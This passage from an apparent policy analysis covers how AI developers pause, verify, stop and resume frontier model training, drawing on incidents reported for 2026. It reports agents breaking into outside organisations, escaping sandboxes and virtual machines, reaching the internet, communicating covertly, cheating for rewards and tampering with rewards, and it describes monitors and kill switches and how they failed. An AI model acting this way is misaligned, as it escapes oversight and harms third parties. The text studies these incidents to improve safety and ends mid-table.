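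Another objection is that a pause takes useful tools away from defenders. Amodei argues that well-built AI will be among the best protections against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. There is some evidence for this. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its recent delay, and that Amodei described this as typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry.

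However, defenders can often keep their tools during a pause. Stopping training leaves existing models available, and a developer that withholds a new model from the public can still give it to people who repair important software. The objection is strongest against withdrawing a released model that defenders already use every day.

Safety researchers also need strong models, because some failures appear only in the most capable ones. A total stop could delay the work that would make it safe to continue. The usual answer is to exempt safety research and do it in isolation. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, but it exempts alignment, security and safety work from the wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic itself draws the line between the two kinds of work. The line is often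 unclear. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. Someone outside the training team should decide which work is exempt.

The remaining worry is that AI capabilities will jump when training resumes, because computers and training methods keep improving during a pause. Suppose the computing power available for training quadruples each year. After a six-week pause, the next run could use about 17% more than the run it replaced, which is a small step. After two years it could use 16 times as much, and the resulting model might be far beyond anything staff had learned to monitor. The developer can avoid this by resuming at the originally planned size and testing the model after each increase. That would take discipline when much larger computers are available and investors are impatient, so this is a serious objection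 to long pauses.

### Keeping a model inside the company

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic who debated internal-only models also discussed a middle course of opening the most capable ones only for certain purposes, such as business, science and mathematics. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk reported in *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) that neither company had made a formal decision.

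Keeping a model inside the company limits misuse, because criminals can't ask it for help. The public can still benefit from some of its results. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, one of Anthropic's mathematicians presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with help from an unreleased version of Claude. Other mathematicians can check a proof without using the model. Checking works less well for software, since a long program may contain a flaw that no reviewer notices.

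Anthropic responded to the debate by saying that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". OpenAI had made much the same point in August, writing that as models become more capable, "the risks associated with developing and testing them internally also ..." (quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). The attack on Hugging Face supports this point, because the model that OpenAI held mostly responsible had never been released.

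Even a perfectly obedient model would be a problem if only one company could use it. The company's staff could find weaknesses in everyone else's software, do research faster than any competitor and use the model to build a stronger one. Outsiders would have much less chance to learn what the model could do. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman wrote in their post of 30 November that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI sells models, so this view suits its interests, but it is a fair argument against keeping the strongest models internal for long.

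Restricting a model to internal use is reasonable when the main danger is misuse, if outside evaluators can examine the model and the company limits its role in building successors. It is a bad choice when staff are unsure what the model will do on its own, because ordinary internal work would give it access to the company's code and infrastructure. Such a model should be run only in isolated tests or not at all.

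### What OpenAI and Anthropic chose in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted who could use Claude Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws, so the company gave it to selected organisations that could use it to repair software before attackers had anything similar. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in a later post that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

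This restriction suited the risk of misuse and gave defenders a head start, but it could not address failures in Anthropic's own tests. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, the company disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Anthropic and OpenAI came to opposite conclusions about pausing. On 14 August, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On 18 August, OpenAI announced it was pausing some training, and Altman said its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted that the two had swapped their usual roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious in public.

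Both companies could have been right, because they were judging different models. But Anthropic's position depended on its staff applying the safeguards every time, so it was a claim about institutional control as well as the models. At the time, no outside evaluator had the access needed to check that claim. METR received that access two months later.

OpenAI also had a reason to pause that the break-even rule leaves out. Several of its senior safety and ethics staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that more researchers would leave without a pause. Losing people who know how to make a model safe is a drawback of continuing, and a company should weigh it against the drawbacks of pausing.

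On 28 September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of a doubt about unauthorized behaviour. This protected customers but not OpenAI's own systems, where an agent that behaved the same way could have more access. An 11-day halt in training and evaluation, begun on 20 September, partly addressed that internal risk, so OpenAI was using two of the more disruptive options at once for the last few days of the month. After the halt ended, protection inside the company depended on new safeguards, such as the rule, reported by unwire.hk, that frontier training must be cut off from the internet.

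Anthropic combined even more options in the plan that Amodei described on 30 November, each for a different danger.

- It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the weights from theft and improve alignment. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by then.
- It pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model.
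- It paused the general release of new frontier models. Tech Trenches says that for some of them the hold will last until classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, improve.
- It began the 14-day wait, to slow the process by which each model helps to build the next.

Mathur reported that Anthropic used the delay in pretraining to set up highly restricted computing clusters and started moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. A pause needs this kind of work if it is to teach or repair anything. The length of the delay is less convincing, because Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* treated the difference between his recommendation and the actual delay as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

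Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches objects that they never saw the original November date and won't see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes the company changed its schedule. Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling the delays "costly".

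Investors didn't seem worried. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day. The reaction is weak evidence that a short delay costs a company less than executives tend to fear.

### Pausing together

Much of the cost of a pause comes from rivals who carry on. Suppose $40 million of the $60 million cost in the example comes from losing a lead over rivals. If the rivals paused too, the cost would fall to $20 million, and the break-even chance of a fault would fall from 1.2% to 0.4%.

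Alaga and Schuett worked out how such a pause could operate. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and deploying similar models.
3. Other developers hear of the result and pause their own similar models. Nobody publishes research that would help others reproduce the capability.
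4. The developers contain the model, study why it failed and add safeguards.
5. They resume only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

This pause would start only after a test had found a danger, unlike the six-month moratorium proposed in the open letter of March 2023. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% thought that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the paper doesn't set a danger threshold or say how similar two models must be for both to stop. Depending on how broadly similarity is defined, a single failed test could leave most rivals free to continue or halt the whole industry.

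The scheme comes in four versions, which differ in what makes a developer comply.

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Closest arrangement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves |
| Agreement between developers | A promise or contract | OpenAI's proposal for common limits |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails | METR assesses both companies, but neither has promised to pause over the other's results |
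| Law | Regulators and penalties | Amodei's proposed legislation |

### The proposals of November 2026

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a "concrete milestone". He thought AI might help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring could improve. One milestone he suggested was a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

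Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later, arguing that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

The limits would rest partly on perplexity, the measure of how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, testers take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

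Perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4.

Perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the same passage a probability of 1 in 4,096. If one company's software splits the passage into six tokens and the other's splits it into four, the models have perplexities of 4 and 8, although they predicted the text equally well. Testers could fix this by calculating the score per character on an agreed text, which they would have to keep secret so that developers couldn't train models on it.

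In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. The law he outlined in November would require developers to assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use and release. Developers would also have to accept embedded evaluators and wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. If a model reached a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, the developer couldn't train it further or deploy it.

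The two companies agree on more than the contrast suggests. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, a Spanish-language comparison, notes that Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, and that both plans require evidence of safety at each threshold. They differ mainly over who decides, since OpenAI's plan relies on agreement between developers. But OpenAI has also asked for regulation. Writing for the company in September, Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that it wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety rules based on capability.

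Amodei's plan is stronger because it covers training and internal use and gives someone outside the company the power to say no. It could still fail in practice. Although thezvi supports most of it, he fears developers could write risk reports that satisfy the law but reveal little. He says Anthropic has already written one framework for California's law and keeps another as its real policy.

### Verification, enforcement and competition law

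Developers can trust a joint pause only if each knows that the others have stopped. Inspectors could count the chips in large data centres and check records of how they were used. This would make a huge training run difficult to hide, but the same chips also serve customers and run safety tests, so heavy use alone proves little. Inspectors would need to see which jobs were running, and developers would worry about their methods leaking to rivals. Work on better algorithms is even harder to detect, because a small team can do it without a large data centre.

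OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke its commitments. Alaga and Schuett suggest protected channels for whistleblowers, an outside body with the right to read documents and interview staff, and contracts that make developers liable for breaking their promises. Contracts would bind only the companies that signed them. If one strong developer refused to sign, the others would again have to weigh pausing against losing their lead. Agreement between countries is even harder, and Amodei warns that authoritarian governments might break a deal in secret.

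Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. Rival companies that agree to delay their products may be forming an illegal cartel, even if their motive is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from an association of engineers, which had argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Alaga and Schuett name antitrust law as a particular difficulty for their scheme.

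Developers could reduce the antitrust risk of coordinating a pause by reporting test results to an independent auditor or regulator, which would then notify the other developers, so rivals never discussed their plans directly. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei wants governments to help organise safety talks and grant limited exemptions from antitrust rules. An exemption should cover the safety threshold and the length of the pause but not prices or customers, because companies could otherwise use a pause to protect their profits. A law requiring every developer to stop at the same threshold would avoid most of the problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another. Until such a law exists, developers that also sell in Europe would need to satisfy both EU and American competition rules.

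## Carrying out a pause

A decision to pause doesn't stop anything by itself. Agents keep running until someone finds the right jobs and ends them, and staff who haven't heard about the decision may start new ones. A developer can carry out a pause in six steps:

1. Name what stops and what continues.
2. Put one person in charge.
3. Halt the work.
4. Confirm that it has halted.
5. Preserve the records.
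6. Tell staff, affected parties and regulators.

Some of these steps overlap. For example, developers need to tell staff about the pause at the start and save some records before the work ends.

### From the order to a confirmed halt

A pause order should be specific enough that two engineers who read it would stop the same jobs. After an agent in training reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI paused "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly) for our most capable models", as quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). Inference means running a model to produce output. The wording covers much more than the run that failed, and "defined broadly" makes it harder for a team to argue that its tool is exempt. But outsiders can't tell which models counted as the most capable. An internal order could avoid this by listing the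 models, every version trained from them and the jobs that use them.

It should also list what continues. OpenAI's monitoring relies on models, so an order to stop every model would switch off the monitors too.

The person in charge needs authority over every team whose work has to stop, and a deputy for nights and weekends. Otherwise each team may assume that another team, or an automatic system, has ended the job. Something like this seems to have happened on 20 September. The monitors flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI found an automatic stop had not happened as expected, which confused the people responding.

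Someone other than the person who ended the jobs should then check records of computing use and network traffic to confirm that the jobs have ended. In July, OpenAI's staff reported that a whole family of models had been shut down, but six days later they found one version still available.

Ending a job can erase its temporary files, including messages that agents left for one another. If an agent is doing damage, staff should first cut off its network access, then copy its files and logs, then end the job. If they can't do this within minutes, stopping the damage matters more than keeping a complete record.

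Good records help a company find out whom it has harmed. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and by 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Records also help a company correct its first assessment of an incident. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found further cases in which agents had reached outside services. Some alerts had seemed harmless because the agent didn't get the information it was looking for, even though it had contacted the service.

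A company should tell affected parties before it fully understands what happened, so that they can check their own systems. OpenAI was slow to do this in the Australian case. According to Mediafax, it discovered its agent's access on 11 August but did not tell the government until 10 September. Australian officials had no reason to look for the problem during those 30 days.

Developers may tell regulators about a pause even when no law requires it. A White House official told Axios in August that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra. OpenAI's September disclosure framework covers unauthorized actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. An incident can qualify without having caused harm, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. That threshold is sensible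 because developers could otherwise delay disclosure by waiting for proof of harm.

### OpenAI's pause in July and August

OpenAI's summer pause was several pauses with different scopes. The first covered its research clusters and began immediately after the attack on Hugging Face came to light. OpenAI restored a more limited and secure way to execute code "fairly quickly". Some of the remaining jobs then resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first.

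| Activity | How long OpenAI stopped it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters, where runs could execute code or use internet tools | From July, for a period that varied by job | Limited code execution returned first; staff then reviewed each job |
| RL training of the latest models intended for deployment, including some training for Astra | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
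| Astra and cyber-related jobs that didn't meet the new security requirements | From August, until engineers moved and upgraded them | Some met the requirements by 18 August; many were still waiting |
| The largest planned frontier RL run | Until 28 August | OpenAI restarted it under new safety and security requirements |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September | OpenAI called the hold temporary |

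During the two-week halt, engineers strengthened the research environments, tried to break into them, and extended monitoring to more of the work. They isolated jobs that run model-written code, removed vulnerable services that many jobs had shared, and reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges. They also designed the network so that one compromised job alone could not open a route to the internet. The agents had exploited shared services in July, so these repairs addressed a known cause.

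Much of OpenAI's work continued during the pause, including smaller training runs and evaluations, other research, and work on products for customers, as Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

OpenAI says the changes required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total cost. Experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the value of the delayed research, which may well be larger.

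For as long as it runs, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computing that it covers, though the amount varies a lot between jobs. If monitored inference took up 30% of a developer's computing, for example, the monitoring would add 6% to the total. A spokesperson said the 20% figure reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

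OpenAI announced the two-week halt on 18 August, after it had ended, and didn't give its start and end dates. Nobody outside the company could have checked it at the time. The 28 August restart is easier to assess, because OpenAI had said beforehand that the run was on hold and what it wanted to do before proceeding.

### Anthropic's narrower halts

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the company's own pauses. After discovering that its models had carried out three break-ins in an outside company's test environment, Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings for training tasks, for several weeks.

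OpenAI paused RL on its latest models intended for release, while Anthropic paused it on certain types of task. Anthropic's method disrupts less training if the danger comes from a few kinds of task, but staff have to identify those tasks correctly. Pausing by model is safer when staff don't know where a failure will come from.

During the halt, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Engineers changed the version used in training so that the model wouldn't learn to avoid being caught. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices such as checking the sandbox before each evaluation and ending any run that goes beyond its permitted scope. By the end of August, both kinds of cyber evaluation and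 most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that both rivals had now paused some work. If Anthropic's RL pause began around 30 July, when the company disclosed the break-ins, the pause was probably still under way on 14 August, when the company said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models. The pause and the August statement are compatible, since pausing some tasks isn't the same as pausing a model. But the statement would have given readers little idea that any training had stopped.

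Anthropic had carried out a more preventive pause in April. It was creating RL environments faster than staff could check them, so for about a month it froze all changes to the ones in use. Staff found problems in more than 10% of them, such as broken tasks and graders that a model could fool, and returned those environments to use only after repairing them. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict conditions for each team to meet before returning to its previous work.

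An Anthropic experiment suggests why flawed training environments matter. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which it could cheat. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own rewards. Anthropic's released models misbehaved less in the cyber simulations. Because the experiment concentrated the flawed environments, it doesn't show how much harm a few would do among thousands of good ones.

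A pause also leaves a model with whatever habits it has already learned. In February, Anthropic saw that Mythos Preview was learning to cheat for rewards, so it returned to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training environments. It lost only three days of training because staff noticed the problem early and had kept the copy.

### Who should be able to stop a run

OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies to top-priority alerts, which indicate a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams that receive one can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Separately, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern.

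The rule's best feature is that nobody has to prove the agent is dangerous. But even if everyone follows the rule, the agent could keep working for up to an hour. The run on 20 September lasted much longer than that, although it isn't clear whether the alert had top priority. Reviewers can also be too quick to call an alert a false alarm. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about RL environments, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

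One remedy is to let many people stop a run on their own authority. The drawback is that even careful people sometimes make mistakes. Suppose that 50 people can each stop a run, and that each of them wrongly stops a sound run 2% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful stop is:

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, one member's misjudgment is enough to cause a mistaken action. Adding members therefore makes a mistaken action more likely, even if each new member is as careful as the rest.

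A developer could require two or three people to agree before they stop a run. The table shows the effect of this rule if each person also had a 5% chance of spotting a real fault and trying to stop the run.

| People who must agree | Sound runs stopped | Faulty runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 64% | 92% |
| Two | 26% | 72% |
| Three | 8% | 46% |

Requiring three people to stop a run prevents most wrongful stops, but more than half of the faulty runs would continue. It is better to let one person stop a run and to keep wrongful stops short. With these numbers, a run would have one wrongful stop on average (50 × 0.02). If the run takes two weeks and each stop lasts three days, wrongful stops add about 21% to its length. If someone reviews each stop within 30 minutes and lets a sound run continue, wrongful stops add about 0.15%.

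If many people can stop a training run, stops need to be short, reviews need to be quick, and the training software needs to be able to continue from where it left off. A stop shouldn't expire just because nobody has reviewed it. Otherwise, a dangerous run could restart because a reviewer was slow. Far fewer people should have the authority to restart a run or release a model. A mistaken stop wastes some time, but if 50 people could each publish a model's weights, any one of them could make a mistake that can't be undone.

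Toyota's car factories are a well-known example of how to stop work with little disruption. A worker who sees a defect pulls a cord, which calls a team leader. The line stops only if the leader hasn't dealt with the problem by the time the car reaches a fixed point. Workers can pull the cord often because most pulls don't stop the line.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is similar, but an agent might attack another company's servers during the review, whereas a loose bolt does no damage before the team leader arrives. It would be safer to suspend the agent before investigating a serious alert. OpenAI already does this with the long-running model whose internal use it paused in July. A monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. That is an easy way to handle minor problems, but someone who wants the task finished shouldn't be the only reviewer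 of a serious problem.

The longer the stop, the more senior the person who decides on it should be. An engineer or an automatic monitor might suspend one run for a few hours, a head of safety outside the training team might stop a model for several days, and the chief executive or the board might stop a whole class of work for weeks. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can halt the release of a model, but its chair, Zico Kolter, wouldn't say whether it had ever done so, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, published in November 2025. Outsiders therefore have no record that shows how willing the committee is to use this power.

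### A central stopping system

Control Room, the system that OpenAI announced on 9 November, is meant to make a stop order take effect across its research infrastructure. Each research job needs central authorisation to get output from a model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that if staff or a monitor withdraws the authorisation, the job loses access to model output within 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

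If Control Room fails, all requests for model output are refused. An outage could therefore halt research across the company, and staff may be tempted to build a way around Control Room. But allowing requests during an outage would be worse, because an agent that disabled Control Room could then carry on.

Researchers must also link every job that runs agents to an approved safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough in a stated setting. These links could help staff choose what to pause. If they discover that one safety case relied on a false assumption, they can look for every other job that depends on that safety case.

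CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when the stop order reaches Control Room. In the September incident, a faster switch would have helped only if a person or an automatic system had used it sooner. CIOL also notes that a job's underlying process may continue after the job loses access to the model, so staff still need to check whether any code the agent started is still running. OpenAI hasn't published independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped this way, or how many of those stops were mistakes.

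### Pausing a model that customers already use

A released model needs a wider range of responses, because stopping it completely also harms customers who have done nothing wrong. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, proposed five kinds:

- limits on users, such as blocking a group that misuses the model;
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on the outputs it can produce each hour;
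- limits on capabilities or features, such as filtering its answers;
- limits on uses, such as a ban on high-stakes applications;
- shutdown, from withdrawing the model to destroying it.

A developer can combine restrictions to suit the danger. Filters can block designs for biological weapons, for instance, while a limit on how often the model can be used can slow the production of misinformation. Neither would be enough if the model were taking many kinds of harmful action on its own.

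The framework has four stages, borrowed from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate them with a hypothetical company that raises its limit on prompts per hour, which lets users run agents for much longer. Journalists then discover that some users are using agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in areas such as emergency services and energy. It warns customers and the authorities, identifies the people responsible, and lifts the limit several months later.

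The response works because the company already had a plan for this type of misuse and a list of customers who couldn't safely lose access. Without the list, executives would have to choose between leaving the danger in place and possibly cutting off an emergency service.

A shutdown can also harm defenders. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended its latest models soon after opening Mythos to more than 150 organisations, which frustrated its cybersecurity and technology customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, thought access to Mythos didn't necessarily need restricting yet but might in future. A developer could reduce the harm by arranging a less capable substitute before releasing a model.

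Restrictions on a model with open weights would be largely unenforceable, so O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework. The developer can remove its own download page and publish a warning, but people who already have the weights can keep running the model on their own computers and share it with others.

### Signs of a pause in name only

A company can announce a pause and change very little. Employees and outside assessors can look for several signs of this:

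- Managers exempt the teams that do most of the risky work, or relabel ordinary research as safety research.
- The work moves to another model version, another computing cluster or an outside partner.
- The announcement doesn't say which activities have stopped, when they stopped or who is in charge.
- The company stops only work that it had already finished or planned to delay.
- Nobody independent of the paused teams has confirmed that the jobs ended.

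During a pause, work can move to other systems without anyone trying to cheat. In August, Anthropic was building controls to prevent its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. An engineer with a deadline might also use whatever system still works. To detect this, an assessor should compare each model's computing use before and after the stop. Total computing use is less helpful because a company may reasonably give the idle machines to other projects.

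By these signs, OpenAI's August pause looks fairly real. The company named several of the activities it had stopped, admitted that many jobs were still waiting and gave a date for restarting the largest run. But almost everything the public knows about the pause comes from OpenAI, and no outside assessor has published a check of whether the work stopped.

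## Deciding when to resume

A developer can end a pause on a set date or when staff have produced specified evidence. A date is the simplest option, and staff, customers and investors can plan around it. But two weeks of waiting won't repair a sandbox, and if training will resume on the fifteenth day whatever happens, the training team has little reason to look for more problems before then. Requiring evidence gives the people who most want to resume training a reason to gather it.

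If a pause has no dates and the evidence needed to end it is hard to get, executives will come under pressure to lower the standard. A developer can reduce this pressure by setting review dates. On each date, somebody either lifts the pause and cites the evidence or, if the evidence is missing, extends it in writing. Anthropic's six-week delay has roughly this form, because Amodei said he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied. A fixed period with no evidence requirement makes sense when the aim is only to slow development, as with Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to build the next.

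### What staff need to establish

Before a restart, staff should know what caused the failure. The best test is to reproduce the failure, remove the suspected cause and see whether it stops. OpenAI's July repair would have failed this test, because agents were back online the day after testing resumed. If nobody can find the cause, the developer has to restrict the model so tightly that a repeat of the failure would do little harm.

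People who didn't build the remedy should test it. Engineers who design a remedy tend to test it against the attack they had in mind, but an agent will try anything that works.

Staff should also search for similar weaknesses, and they need some idea of how many they have missed. Ecologists have the same problem when they count fish in a lake, and their method, called capture–recapture, works here too. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses, another team searches separately and finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The other team found half of the first team's weaknesses. If it also found about half of all the weaknesses that exist, then:

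Total ≈ 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different weaknesses, so about five remain. If only three weaknesses had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 100 and 68 would remain. The estimate is usually too low, because a weakness that is hard for one team to find is often hard for the other. It will be even further below the true number if both teams rely on the same AI model.

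Finally, somebody has to give the staff who object to the restart a written reply, although it doesn't have to persuade them.

### OpenAI's September pause

The failure that led to OpenAI's September pause happened on 20 September, according to OpenAI's own statement of 23 October, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Singh, writing for Reuters the same day, wrongly put it on 2 September. The later date also fits the length of the pause, since IT之家 reported from OpenAI's November post that training stopped for 11 days, and it resumed on 1 October.

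By September, OpenAI had removed live internet access from the training of its frontier models and built an "offline world" of saved web pages where the models could practise browsing and using applications. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a mistake in the network's settings, gained limited internet access and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

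OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again, KQED reported. This condition is about evidence, but only OpenAI could judge whether it had been met. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a good decision in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She added that there "isn't any settled science for how to develop AI safely", so all the companies are improvising.

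In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi reported that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party approved its guardrails, though thezvi wasn't sure the case had merit.

During the pause, OpenAI used its best hacking models to run teams of agents that attacked its own research environments. After July the company had cut most of the connections that a model might use to reach the internet, but had kept some for tasks such as logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of these, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also escaped from virtual machines, which are meant to separate an agent from the computer it runs on, and found a covert way to communicate. OpenAI patched its software, tightened the network,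 reported the flaws to the suppliers and added checks for agents that try to collaborate.

RL training and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October, still without live internet access. The rule was much the same as before the pause, but OpenAI could now enforce it better. OpenAI says its agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This doesn't rule out routes that were difficult to exploit or that the monitors would have noticed, so OpenAI was still relying partly on its monitors and on its ability to stop a run in time. The automatic stop had failed on 20 September, and OpenAI didn't announce its central stopping system until 9 November, so it isn't clear how far OpenAI had fixed that problem when training resumed.

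OpenAI also needs a clear condition for lifting its ban on live internet access. It says the ban will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but hasn't explained what those safeguards would be, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, from a review that had ended in August.

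### Whether the first pause ended too soon

OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on 28 August, and the second failure came 23 days later, which suggests that the company had resumed too soon. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn, cited both failures when he argued that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*).

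OpenAI's defenders could reply that the August work had succeeded, because the new monitors flagged the agent within 15 minutes. In July, the decisive alert came 11 days after agents got back online. The old monitoring might have missed the September failure entirely. That failure was also much less serious, since it involved a query to a chatbot rather than an attack on another company.

A rough calculation shows why a repeat escape within 23 days should lower confidence in OpenAI's repairs. Suppose that escapes would average one a year if the repairs had worked and one a month if they hadn't. The chance of at least one escape in 23 days would then be about 6% if the repairs worked and 54% if they didn't. Someone who was 70% confident in the repairs on 28 August should have been only about 21% confident after 20 September. These rates are invented, but confidence should fall under almost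 any plausible rates.

Better monitoring explains why OpenAI learned of the failure so quickly. It doesn't explain why the failure was possible. The August pause seems to have produced good evidence that staff would notice an escape and poor evidence that the sandbox would prevent one. That may be an acceptable basis for a small run under close watch, but it is a weak one for a company's largest. (It isn't clear from the public accounts whether the agent came from the run that restarted on 28 August. If it didn't, the same doubt applies to whatever run it did come from.)

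The table compares the two restarts on the evidence that OpenAI has made public.

| Evidence | Restart on 28 August | Restart on 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| Cause found | Partly; OpenAI knew which services the agents had exploited but not how much training rewards had contributed | OpenAI found the network mistake; why the model looked for a way out is less clear |
| Remedy tested by others | OpenAI attacked its own environments | OpenAI's own models attacked them |
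| Similar weaknesses searched for | Some connections stayed open, with weaknesses that OpenAI found later | A much larger search, which covered those connections |
| Dissent answered | Not known | Not known |

The October restart was better justified, mainly because of the search for weaknesses. OpenAI might have found many of the same weaknesses in August if it had put as much computing power into looking.

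### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument that lays out the reasons for a restart so that other people can challenge them. A critic can point to the exact step they doubt and explain why. Their reason for doubt is called a defeater, and the author must answer it or openly accept the risk.

Here is a short example with invented numbers.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
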